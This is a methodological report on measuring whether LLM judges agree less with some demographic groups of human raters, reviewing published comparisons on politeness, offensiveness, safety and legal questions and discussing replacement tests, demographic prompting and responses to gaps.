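### Which cells to test, explore or leave out

Four races and two genders make eight cells and 28 possible comparisons between them. At the 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance even if the judge matched every cell equally. The evaluator should therefore sort the cells before seeing the judge's ratings. These limits are rules of thumb, using the rater SD of 0.107:

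| Treatment | When to use it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Fix in advance | There is a specific reason to expect a problem, and the cell has at least 50 raters | The raw gap and its interval, after Holm's correction |
| Explore | The cell has at least 5 raters but lacks either the numbers or a specific reason | Raw and pooled estimates, intervals and sensitivity to the prior, all labelled exploratory |
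| Leave unreported | The cell has fewer than 5 raters | The number of raters, merged with other small cells if it could identify someone |

A study might examine Black women as a group because the judge will screen abuse aimed at them, or because an earlier study found a gap for them. Most studies can recruit enough raters for only two or three such groups. With 50 raters, the 95% interval for a group's average agreement is about ±0.03, compared with ±0.08 for seven raters and ±0.09 for five.

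For exploratory cells, it is sensible to report significance with and without a correction for multiple tests, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did. A gap found in one of these cells is a reason to recruit more people from that cell and test for the gap again with new ratings.

Raters in an unreported cell still count towards the figures for their race and their gender. The report should say that the judge's agreement with raters in that cell is unknown. If the judge's decisions will affect people in that cell, the evaluator should recruit more raters from it before anyone relies on the judge.

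## What published comparisons have found

Most published comparisons find that judges agree less with Black raters than with white raters, usually by a small amount. Findings on gender, age, education and region are weaker or vary by task. Researchers disagree about whether gaps of this size matter.

Five of the six studies below had judges rate texts. The sixth, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), asked models and people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should last.

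| Study | Models | Material | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B | POPQUORN offensiveness and politeness | Distance from the group's mean |
| Schäfer and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same two tasks | Distance from individual ratings |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters | The same two tasks, and intimacy of tweets | Similarity of distributions (s) |
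| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same two tasks, and toxicity in NLPositionality and Wikipedia comments | Exact match with individual ratings |
| Lai and colleagues | Four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | Offensive messages, with raters from many world regions | Similarity of disagreement patterns |
| Patel and colleagues | 26, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Legal reasonableness | Similarity of answers across 25 questions |

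All the results below come from prompts that did not ask the judge to imitate any group.

### The racial gap on POPQUORN

Sun and colleagues tested nine models. On politeness, all nine were further from the mean ratings of Black and Asian raters than from those of white raters. On offensiveness, six were significantly further from Black raters' means than from white raters' means, two showed no significant difference, and Tulu2-7B, a small open-weight model, was slightly closer to Black raters. The paper's statement that every model was closer to white raters on both tasks is therefore a little too strong.

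Comparing these results with the distances from individual ratings helps to separate a real gap from noise. The figures are points on a five-point scale, and a positive number means the judge was further from that group than from white raters:

| | Black, offensiveness | Asian, offensiveness | Black, politeness | Asian, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from group means, nine models | −0.07 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
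| The same, GPT-4 only | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Distance from individual ratings, GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Distance from individual ratings, Claude | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The gap for Black raters is about the same size with group means as with individual ratings. The gap for Asian raters mostly disappears when Schäfer and colleagues use individual ratings, and none of their four estimates for Asian raters is significant. On politeness, the 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from about −0.22 to 0.06, which excludes the 0.17 that GPT-4 showed on group means. The difference between the models could explain this, but noise in the group means is a likelier explanation because so few Asian raters saw each email.

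The spread of the group means also suggests noise. White raters' means for offensive comments had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.27 for Black raters and 1.15 for Asian raters. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.29 in every group, as assumed earlier for this dataset, means of one or two ratings would have standard deviations of about 1.1 for Black raters and 1.2 for Asian raters, even if all three groups saw the comments the same way.

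Occhipinti and colleagues report gaps between white and Black raters as differences in s, which are hard to compare with distances in points. On a five-point scale, s falls by 0.25 for each point of earth mover's distance, so their average gap of 0.047 for instruction-tuned models corresponds to 0.19 points, and the gap of 0.089 for base models to 0.36 points. The gap for instruction-tuned models is close to the gap in individual ratings, although unequal numbers of raters probably enlarge it.

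Results differed between tasks, which the average does not show. All 12 instruction-tuned models matched White raters better than Black raters on politeness and intimacy, but only nine did on offensiveness, where the average gap fell to 0.023, or 0.09 points. Six of the 12 models matched Asian raters best on politeness, which is further evidence against a general gap for Asian raters.

These studies agree with each other partly because they share raters. POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings come from 262 people, of whom about 33 are Black, and its politeness ratings come from 506 others, of whom about 60 are Black. If the 33 Black offensiveness raters were unusual, every study that used their ratings would get an unusual result, however many models it tested. The gap in intimacy ratings is more independent support because those ratings come from a different dataset. The correlations that Alipour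 and colleagues found in four other datasets are also more independent support, although noise affects them too.

### How a judge's general strictness can produce a gap

A judge that rates everything too low will be furthest from the groups that rate highest, which may explain much of the racial gap on politeness. Without demographic prompting, the judges that Occhipinti and colleagues tested rated emails 0.38 for politeness on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while people rated them 0.58. The difference equals 0.8 points on the original five-point scale.

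In the same data, Black raters scored emails about 0.12 points higher than white raters did, and Asian raters scored them about 0.10 points lower. A judge that underrated nearly every email would therefore be about 0.12 points further from Black raters than from white raters, and about 0.10 points closer to Asian raters than to white raters. The observed gaps in individual ratings were 0.14 and 0.15 points for Black raters, and −0.08 and 0.00 points for Asian raters.

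GPT-4o and Claude are not among the models that underrated politeness in that study, but the labels in their prompts could have had the same effect. Schäfer and colleagues gave the models five labels ending with "extremely polite", while the human scale ended with "very polite". "Very polite" was therefore the fourth point for a model but the fifth for a person. The offensiveness labels had the same mismatch.

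The offset probably explains less of the gap on offensiveness, because many of these ratings are at the bottom of the scale, where a judge can't rate any lower than people do. A lenient judge would again be further from Black raters, whose means averaged 2.10, than from white raters, whose means averaged 1.87.

A judge that overrates offensiveness would have the opposite tendency, which could be why Tulu2-7B was closer to Black raters.

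A gap caused by an offset in ratings is a real difference in agreement, but it doesn't show that the judge fails to identify what one group finds polite or offensive. To tell whether an offset explains the gap, an evaluator needs the signed difference between the judge's ratings and each group's, which none of these comparisons reports for an unprompted judge.

### Education, age and gender

Occhipinti and colleagues found that, across three tasks combined, every model they tested best matched college-educated raters, but the results varied by task. All 12 instruction-tuned models best matched this group on politeness, while nine of them best matched raters with a high school education or less on offensiveness. On intimacy, the models were evenly split.

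Brown and colleagues found the same reversal using different models and measuring agreement by exact matches. Their three judges agreed with college-educated raters more often on politeness and less often on offensiveness. The politeness result fits the offset described above, because Pei and Jurgens found that raters with degrees scored emails as less polite, which puts their scores closer to those of a judge that underrates politeness. But both studies that found the reversal used the same POPQUORN raters, so it could also be specific to those raters.

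Schäfer and colleagues found a much larger education gap. GPT-4o's and Claude's politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points closer to those of every other educational group than to those of raters who had not finished high school. Those raters supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings. At about 22 sampled ratings per person, these probably came from three or four people.

Comparing the larger groups with each other gives a better idea of the gap:

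| Politeness, compared with raters with a high school diploma | GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | 0.09 points closer | 0.11 points closer |
| Graduate degree | 0.02 points closer | 0.07 points closer |

These differences are a fraction of the published ones.

The same study found that both models' offensiveness ratings were further from older raters' than from younger raters', but their politeness ratings were not. The paper rounds the coefficient to 0.01 points per year of age, so the models could be 0.2 to 0.6 points further from a rater who is 40 years older. For Claude, the difference is probably near the lower end, because the coefficient for one of its two prompts rounds to zero.

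Occhipinti and colleagues found that most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest raters, while base models were generally closest to the oldest. But the closest age band varied by task, and splitting the raters into eight bands left few in each.

Published comparisons have found only small gender gaps. On politeness, five of the nine models in Sun and colleagues were significantly closer to women's mean ratings than to men's, by 0.02 to 0.07 points. GPT-4o and Claude were each 0.05 points closer to women's individual ratings, but the difference wasn't significant. The 23 open-weight judges had an average gender gap of less than 0.01 in s, or 0.04 points. On offensiveness, only one of the nine models had a significant gender gap.

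### The case that the gaps are not a substantial concern

Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with language models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. One strength of their study is that they compared the judges with individual ratings, which avoids the noise in group means. They also tested three models from different companies with three prompts each, and corrected for multiple tests.

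Brown and colleagues found that which group the judges agreed with more depended on the dataset. The judges agreed more with white raters on both POPQUORN tasks, but less on the NLPositionality data. They agreed less with men on politeness and on the NLPositionality data, but more on Wikipedia comments. Within each dataset, the three models mostly agreed more with the same groups. Brown and colleagues infer that the gaps come from the raters or the task, since a bias in the models should favour the same group in every dataset.

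The gaps were also small. The paper gives probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55, which appear to be converted regression coefficients rather than match rates, with 0.50 meaning no difference between groups. A value of 0.55 means the odds of a match are about 22% higher for one group than for the comparison group. If the judge matched the comparison group 60% of the time, it would match the other group about 65% of the time at a value of 0.55 and about 56% of the time at 0.46.

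Human disagreement about a text was a far stronger predictor than any demographic attribute, and removing disagreement from the regression hardly changed the demographic results. Other studies lend some support. Schäfer and colleagues found that demographic attributes explained less than 2% of the variation in the distances they measured. Movva and colleagues found no group that clearly stood out, though their groups were small.

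The inference about what causes the differences in agreement is weaker than the evidence for how large they are. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could share a bias that appears on one task but not another. Poor agreement with a judge also affects a group in the same way whether the cause is the model, the task or the raters.

### What merging the groups does to the gap

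Brown and colleagues compared white raters with everyone else. Schäfer and colleagues give separate estimates and rating counts for each racial group, which makes it possible to calculate what the same merger would do to their results. The table shows how much further each judge was from the group than from white raters, in points:

| | Black raters | All non-white raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.22 | 0.11 |
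| Claude, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Merging all non-white raters into one group removes between a third and nearly two-thirds of the gap between white and Black raters. Black raters supplied only about half of the non-white ratings, and both judges were closer to every other non-white group than to Black raters. A comparison of white and non-white raters could therefore show a small gap even when the gap for Black raters is about twice as large.

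Exact matching may shrink the gap further on the two POPQUORN tasks, because it ignores how far apart two ratings are.

Combining three prompts is unlikely to have hidden much of any gap, because the prompts were close paraphrases and a gap would cancel out only if it reversed direction between them. Schäfer and colleagues found almost the same gap for Black raters on offensiveness with two differently worded prompts. It was 0.21 and 0.22 points for GPT-4o, and 0.19 both times for Claude.

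The use of three prompts affects the significance tests, because each human rating appears three times in a model's regression, once per prompt, and the regression treats the three as independent. It also ignores that multiple ratings came from the same person. Some of the significant gaps, including those that point in opposite directions, may therefore be due to chance.

The NLPositionality result is the only one in which the judges favoured non-white raters, and it has three further problems:

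- The human raters judged whether statements were hate speech, but Brown and colleagues asked the models whether they were toxic. Toxicity is a broader category, so the models probably said "yes" more often, which would favour whichever group applied the "hate speech" label most freely.
- Brown and colleagues count 296 white and 766 non-white raters, which makes 28% white. In the data that Santy and colleagues describe, white people supplied 59% of the hate speech ratings for which ethnicity was known. Brown and colleagues may have counted people of unknown ethnicity as non-white.
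- They list 1,082 raters, more than twice the 484 who took part in the hate speech task.

The education result for this dataset is also uncertain. According to the text, 253 raters had a college education, but the demographics table lists 253 as the number without one.

The reversal by race is therefore poor evidence that the racial gap depends only on the choice of dataset. On both POPQUORN tasks, where the groups are clearer, these results agree in direction with those of the other studies.

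### Legal judgments

Patel and colleagues extend the question beyond offensive and impolite text. They recruited 500 people. Roughly half gave a reasonable quantity for each of 25 legal situations, and the rest gave an ideal quantity. Each of 26 models answered the "reasonable" version 20 times.

To compare groups, they turned the answers to all 25 questions into a profile and calculated the cosine similarity between the models' profiles and those of each group. A value of 1 means that two profiles have the same pattern. The models were slightly more similar to people who were white, male, older or more educated:

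| Better-matched group | Similarity | Comparison group | Similarity | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White | 0.702 | Non-white | 0.686 | 0.22 |
| 45 and over | 0.706 | 18 to 44 | 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 | 0.25 |

A difference of 0.22 standard deviations means that if one profile were drawn at random from each group, the white one would be closer to the models about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

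All four differences are highly significant in the paper's tests, but those tests use simulated profiles, not people, as the sample. The published statistics imply about 10,000 simulated profiles per group, drawn from the answers of roughly 250 people, of whom about 64 were non-white and 24 were Black. Running more simulations would make any difference look more significant without adding information about people. Each profile also combined answers from different respondents, so it doesn't reflect how any one person answered.

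The human groups disagreed very little. Only three of the 25 questions showed a significant difference, two between men and women and one between levels of education. None differed clearly by race or age, so it's hard to say what the models would be getting wrong about non-white or younger respondents.

The models' differences from people in general were far larger. The median person thought 10 days was a reasonable time for the government to detain an immigrant before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. Nearly every model gave 24 hours as reasonable notice for a landlord to enter a home. An evaluator who looked only for gaps between groups would miss both problems.

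### Judges and raters from different world regions

In the largest study by region, the Ghost Annotator, Lai and colleagues found that their models were least similar to young men from sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. As explained earlier, differences of that size would often arise by chance with groups of 130 to 170 people. The paper reports that the similarity scores differed significantly from randomised ones, but gives no test for any single group.

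The method also makes the results hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues summarised each rater's distances from the model by their three quartiles and did the same for the model's profile. They then compared the two sets by cosine similarity, which ignores overall size. A rater with quartiles of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets the same score as one with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, although the second is twice as far from the model.

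It is also unclear whether a high score means agreement. The paper builds the model's profile only from texts where the model's label matched no human's, so a rater who resembles the profile could be someone who often disagrees with the model. The paper describes the profile in one place as showing which moderators the model "least resembles", but elsewhere treats the raters closest to the profile as the best aligned.

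When the model's profile came from the same dataset as the raters, the ranking of groups differed between models. Young women from the Indian cultural region had the lowest score with the smaller Qwen model and the highest with the larger one. The study therefore doesn't reliably show which regions a judge matches best, and none of the other five studies compares regions.

### How consistent the gaps are and how large

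A gap can point the same way in every study and still be small, or be large in one study and never appear again. The table gives the direction and the size separately:

| Attribute | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Race: Black and white raters | Judges usually further from Black raters, with exceptions on offensiveness | 0.14 to 0.22 points on individual ratings |
| Race: Asian and white raters | Judges further from Asian raters' means, but no clear gap on individual ratings | −0.08 to 0.09 points on individual ratings |
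| Gender | Slightly closer to women on politeness, mixed elsewhere | At most 0.07 points on politeness |
| Age | Further from older raters on offensiveness, closer to older people on legal questions | 0.2 to 0.6 points over 40 years on offensiveness |
| Education | Closer to college-educated raters on politeness, but usually not on offensiveness | About 0.1 points on politeness, compared with high school graduates |
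| Region | No reliable pattern | Unknown |

Most of the apparent conflicts between studies have an identifiable cause. The gap for Asian raters appears mainly when a study uses means of one or two ratings. The education gap depends on the task. The racial gap shrinks when researchers merge all non-white raters, and it reverses only in a dataset where the models and the raters answered different questions.

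The studies differ more in how they describe the gaps than in how large the gaps are. Brown and colleagues found a largest gap of about 5 percentage points in match rate, which they consider small. Alipour and colleagues treat demographic gaps as a concern, and they estimated that GPT-4o mini matched Black raters 2.9 points less often than white raters after adding their controls.

Whether a 5-point gap matters depends on how the judge is used. A social scientist measuring whether toxicity rose over a year can usually tolerate the gap if it stays constant. On a large platform that screens comments, it could lead to thousands of decisions a month that one group would dispute. The conclusion that under-representation is not a substantial concern is reasonable for the first use but doesn't apply to the second. Brown and colleagues are more cautious in discussing their limitations, writing that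 their mixed results can't provide clear evidence about bias on subjective tasks.

An average distance can also hide serious errors. A gap of 0.2 points could mean that the judge is one point further from Black raters on a fifth of comments, which might change few decisions. But the gap could also come from the judge being four points further away on one comment in 20, and those might be the comments about race. None of the six studies separates, for each group of raters, the toxic comments that the judge missed from the harmless ones that it flagged, which would help readers judge harm better than another average would.

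None of the six studies tested the frontier models of late 2026. The newest proprietary models they used, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Results for older models don't show a steady trend that would help predict the gaps in newer ones. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a smaller gap between Black and white raters than GPT-3.5 on both tasks, but that the larger of two Tulu2 models had a larger gap than the smaller one. Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger open-weight judges matched raters better on average, which doesn't mean that the gaps between groups were narrower. An evaluator who uses a newer judge will have to measure its gaps directly.

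## Reporting the results and deciding what to do about a gap

Readers of an evaluation need to see how well the judge agrees with each group, how certain that figure is, and which way the judge errs. They can then decide whether to change the judge, limit its use or leave it alone.

### A results table, line by line

The table below gives invented results for a judge that hides comments it rates 3 or higher on a five-point scale of offensiveness. Raters used the same scale, and each rated 50 comments. The judge agrees with a rater if both would hide a comment or both would leave it up.

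| | White raters | Black raters | Asian raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Ratings per comment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with the judge (95% interval) | 80% (78 to 82) | 73% (71 to 75) | 74% (71 to 77) |
| Human ceiling | 78% | 77% | 72% |
| Rater would hide, judge leaves up | 11% | 20% | 14% |
| Judge hides, rater would leave up | 9% | 7% | 12% |
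| Signed difference, in scale points | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Raw gap from white raters, in percentage points | | −7 | −6 |
| Gap on a common mix of comments (95% interval) | | −7 (−10 to −4) | −2 (−6 to 2) |
| Minimum detectable gap | | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The intervals allow for the choice of raters but not of comments, which would widen them a little.

The first three lines show how much data each group supplied. There are only 40 Asian raters, so their interval is wider. They also rated only 400 of the 1,000 comments, so it is worth checking whether those comments were typical. In this example they weren't, because half were contested, compared with 30% of the full set.

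The judge agrees with Black and Asian raters at almost the same rate (73% and 74%), but the groups have different human ceilings, meaning how often two members of a group agree about the same comment. Black raters agree with each other more often than with the judge, so the judge is missing something they share. Asian raters agree with the judge slightly more often than with each other.

The next three lines show the direction of the disagreements. Black raters would have hidden 20% of comments that the judge left up, and would have left up only 7% that it hid. The signed difference is therefore negative, meaning the judge is lenient by their standard. With white raters, the two kinds of disagreement are nearly equally common.

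The raw gaps are 7 and 6 points. On a mix that is 70% clear comments and 30% contested ones, the gap for Asian raters shrinks to 2 points, while the gap for Black raters stays the same because they rated the same comments as white raters.

The minimum detectable gap, corrected here for two comparisons, is the smallest gap the study could reliably detect. The 7-point gap for Black raters is well above it. For Asian raters, the interval includes both no gap and a gap of 6 points, so the report should say that the size of the gap is unknown.

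If 70% of the platform's users are white, 20% Black and 10% Asian, pooled agreement on the common mix is 78%. The report should also include that figure and the weights used to calculate it. It should include the judge's exact version, prompt and cut-off, the number of raters the quality checks removed from each group, and the comparisons the evaluator planned in advance. When the provider updates the model, the evaluator can run the new version on the same comments without collecting new human ratings.

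### Testing the judge as a replacement rater in each group

Some evaluators need a yes-or-no answer about whether a judge can stand in for a human rater. The replacement test from *AltRA-Test* gives one. In its default version, it works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three human ratings, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha across all these panels.
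3. Replace one rating in each panel with the judge's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed one, and add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − all-human alpha).
5. Repeat this 300 times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

Suppose the all-human panels have an alpha of 0.20. The margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.20), or 0.08, so the judge can pass only if the mixed panels' alpha is reliably above 0.12. If people agree almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

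The test performs well when items have a correct answer. On a set of photographs with known labels, nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Safety ratings have no such answer key. On DICES-350, four of 11 judges passed when the panels came from the whole pool of 123 raters: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B. The paper then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, passed in all of them. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only for Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed for Latinx raters and two other groups, all by narrow margins.

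The paper concludes that testing by group exposes a misalignment that the pooled test averages out. That may be right, but a failure for Latinx raters doesn't mean that the judge agrees with them less than with other groups. The test compares the judge with a typical member of each group, and Latinx raters agree with each other more than any other group does, so a judge has to agree with them more to pass. The paper's formulas make it possible to calculate how much more, assuming that the judge uses each label as often as the group does:

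| Group | Raters | Agreement among members (alpha) | Agreement the judge needs with a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The true requirements are somewhat higher, because the judge must pass in 95% of the repeats. A judge whose agreement with every group is 0.10 would fail for Latinx and Black raters and could pass for the other three. This difference is reasonable if the question is whether the judge can replace a Latinx rater, since a group with a shared view loses more from a poor replacement. The evaluator has to compare the agreement figures directly to find out whether the judge agrees less with Latinx raters than with white raters.

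Passing is only weak evidence that the judge shares a group's view when the threshold is close to zero. Eight of the 13 groups fall below the paper's recommended minimum of 0.2 for human agreement. Passes in these groups still provide some evidence, because in the paper's simulations a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1.

The results also depend on who the raters were. The procedure resamples items, and ratings within each item, but always draws from the same 22 Latinx raters. The result therefore applies to new conversations rated by those 22 people, and a narrow failure could easily become a pass with 22 others. All the judges were compared with the same Latinx raters, so the three failures aren't independent evidence.

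Requiring a pass in every group also fails many good judges. If a judge had a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups, it would pass in all of them only about 25% of the time (0.9¹³). To have a 90% chance of passing in all 13, it would need a 99.2% chance in each. The DICES-350 groups overlap, since every rater has an age, an education, a gender and a race, so the chance of passing in all of them is probably higher than 25%. Even so, it isn't surprising that three of the four judges failed in at least one group. The requirement does protect strongly against accepting a bad judge, because a judge that is unacceptable for even one group has at most about a 5% chance of passing in all of them.

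Whether a judge passes also depends on choices in the analysis. Each judge used whichever of four or five prompting techniques worked best for it, but the mathematical guarantee against false passes assumes a prompt chosen without looking at the test data. With panels of ten ratings instead of three, three more judges passed the test on the whole DICES-350 pool. Of two older tests of the same kind, one passed nine judges on that pool and the other passed two. An evaluator who reports a pass or a fail should therefore also report how close the result was.

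### Telling the judge which group to imitate

If a judge agrees too little with Black raters, an obvious fix is demographic prompting, in this case telling the judge to answer as a Black rater. Occhipinti and colleagues tested demographic prompting on 23 open-weight models. They added a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White" before the question and measured how much this changed the similarity score s, calculated with the named group's ratings.

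For the 12 instruction-tuned models the average effect was close to zero. The prompts helped five models, made no difference to two and hurt the other five. That average conceals large differences between groups, particularly on offensiveness:

| Group named in the prompt | Change in s on offensiveness |
|---|---|
| Women | −0.035 |
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Black | −0.074 |
| Black women | −0.087 |

Without any such prompt, the average gap in s between white and Black raters on this task was 0.023. Naming Black raters in the prompt lowered agreement with them by about three times the gap it was meant to close. The 95% interval for Black women, which accounts for variation in the choice of raters and models, runs from −0.132 to −0.051, although the dataset has only about 16 Black women. Having the model state the identity itself in a mock interview instead made the results slightly worse for the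 instruction-tuned models.

The prompts changed the judges' ratings by the wrong amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 more offensive than the average of all raters, but naming Black raters in the prompt raised the judges' ratings by 0.080, about 50% too much. Naming women raised the judges' ratings by 0.039, although women's own ratings were almost exactly average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype of people who take offence easily.

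Overshooting alone doesn't explain the loss of agreement. The prompt would move a judge that started at the average of all raters from 0.052 below Black raters to 0.028 above them, which is closer. The judge would end up further away only if it started more than 0.012 above the average. The loss of 0.074 is close to 0.080, the most that a uniform shift of 0.080 could cause. This suggests that the judges already rated most comments at least as offensive as Black raters did, so almost any increase took them further away.

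The same kind of shift can look like a success. On politeness, the judges rated emails lower than every group did, and the prompts mostly raised the judges' ratings and improved agreement. But only five of 11 prompts moved the ratings toward the named group's difference from the average. For example, Asian raters scored emails lower than average, but the prompt that named them raised the judges' ratings. An evaluator could correct a general offset like this by adding a constant to the judge's ratings, without naming any group.

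Other studies also found mixed effects. Sun and colleagues asked models how offensive or polite a person from a given group would find a text. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black raters' offensiveness ratings but made no difference for GPT-4, and it made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings. Some models also refused to answer more often when the prompt named Black people.

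Describing the rater in more detail doesn't solve the problem. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available attributes with five open-weight models. Agreement was usually best with one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them. On toxicity, four of the five models improved, and Mistral 7B's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, adding race lowered one Llama model's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. The reported gains are probably overstated, because eight attributes allow 255 combinations and the best one will score well partly by luck. Testing that combination again on new ratings would correct for this.

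A judge can imitate a group well only if it can predict where the group differs from others. Movva and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4 each DICES-350 conversation and asking it to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, which of two groups had found the conversation less safe. They compared white raters with Black, Asian and Latinx raters in turn. GPT-4's predictions had almost no correlation with the real differences.

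They also looked only at conversations that the minority group had called unsafe at least 20 percentage points more often than white raters had. GPT-4's predictions for these were no different from its predictions for conversations on which the groups had agreed. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds because, with about 25 raters in each group, a difference of 20 points will sometimes arise by chance, and no model could predict those cases. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the test is worth repeating on newer ones.

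*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of prompting. It asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of telling them to answer as a member of that group, and compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 people in the group. For women, one answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

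This is useful when the alternative is one or two ratings, as it is for small groups in many sparse datasets. But an average of three to five yes-or-no ratings is easy to beat. If 30% of a group finds a comment toxic, an average of five ratings will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. A model can also do well on this measure by predicting which comments most people find toxic, even if it can't predict how groups differ. When Amin and colleagues measured sensitivity to group differences separately, they found cases where human raters still did better. They recommend people over models for rare or intersectional groups, and wherever participation matters in itself. They also found that letting a model reason first could make its estimates worse, because it began applying a rubric instead of estimating opinion.

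An evaluator who wants to try demographic prompting should test it separately for each group named in the prompts, using ratings that weren't used to choose the prompt. The evaluator still needs to recruit raters from those groups, because only their ratings can show whether the prompting worked.

### Other ways to respond to a gap

Revising the rubric is usually the easiest response to a gap, and it works best when the disagreements have something in common. In Movva and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about advice that looked harmless. When a user confessed to cheating on a spouse, the chatbot replied that it would "always advocate open and honest communication". GPT-4 rated this completely safe, but 77% of the human raters rated it unsafe. GPT-4's instructions didn't mention advice, so adding a sentence about it might bring GPT-4's ratings closer to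 theirs.

If there is a gap between groups, the evaluator should read the items on which the judge contradicts one group but not the other. In the invented results, those are mostly comments that Black raters would hide and the judge leaves up. If many of them mock a dialect, for example, the evaluator can add instructions for such comments to the rubric. The evaluator should then test the new rubric on different comments. Movva and colleagues chose their own prompt this way, developing it on one set of conversations and testing it on another.

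If the judge is simply too lenient, the evaluator can lower the cut-off. This affects every group. Suppose a lower cut-off hides another 11% of comments, and that Black raters would hide most of these but white raters would not:

| | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at the old cut-off | 80% | 73% |
| Extra comments that the rater would also hide | +4 | +8 |
| Extra comments that the rater would leave up | −7 | −3 |
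| Agreement at the new cut-off | 77% | 78% |

The gap almost disappears, but agreement with white raters falls by 3 points. If agreement with Asian raters stays the same, agreement pooled across the platform's users falls from 78.4% to 77.3%. Statistics can't settle whether the change is an improvement.

Keeping human raters for the affected items avoids some of this trade-off but takes raters' time. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 comments a month and 6% of them are about race. Three ratings for each of those comments would take about 78 hours a month at the pace of POPQUORN's raters, who typically rated 50 comments in 13 minutes. The raters should include people from the group that the judge matches badly. The platform should choose the comments by topic or target, because Movva and colleagues' results give no reason to trust a judge to identify those on which groups will disagree.

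A useful first check is how much of the gap those comments could explain. If 6% of the comments in the study are about race, they can account for at most 6 points, even if the judge matches every white rater and no Black rater on them. At least 1 point of the 7-point gap in the invented results would then have to come from other comments.

Reporting several verdicts makes sense when nobody has to make a single decision. Someone comparing two chatbots could report that 12% of one chatbot's replies are unsafe by white raters' standard and 19% by Black raters' standard. The choice of standard matters only if it changes the chatbots' ranking, and readers need to know when it does. The separate verdicts must come from human ratings or from estimates the evaluator has checked against them, for the reasons given above about prompting. A platform that has to hide a comment or leave it up must choose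 one standard, although it can let users set their own cut-off.

When the evaluator doesn't know enough to repair the judge, the right response is to restrict its use. The judge in the example could still track whether offensive comments are becoming more common, provided its leniency stays constant, but it shouldn't be the only check on complaints from Black users.

| What the results show | Reasonable first response |
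|---|---|
| The judge errs in the same direction for every group | Adjust the ratings or the cut-off |
| The gap comes mostly from one kind of item | Revise the rubric and test it on new items, or use human raters for those items |
| The groups disagree with each other about the same items | Report several verdicts, or choose a standard openly |
| The interval is too wide to tell | Recruit more raters and restrict the judge's use until the results are in |

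### Whom the judge should agree with

People who choose between judges disagree about what a good one should achieve. Suppose 80% of users belong to group A and 20% to group B, and there are three candidates:

| | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Pooled agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 84% | 64% | 80% | 20 points |
| Judge Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Judge Z | 79% | 73% | 77.8% | 6 points |

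Someone who wants to match the pool will choose X, someone who wants to match every group equally will choose Y, and someone who wants to protect the worst-matched group will choose Z.

The case for matching the pool is that many uses need one answer per item. *AltRA-Test* makes this argument for labels used to train or score models, where the judgment that raters converge on matters most. Pooled agreement also counts every user equally, as long as the weights reflect the users and not whoever was easiest to recruit. The objection is that pooled agreement barely protects small groups. If group B were 5% of users, a judge that contradicted its members every time would lose only 5 points of pooled agreement.

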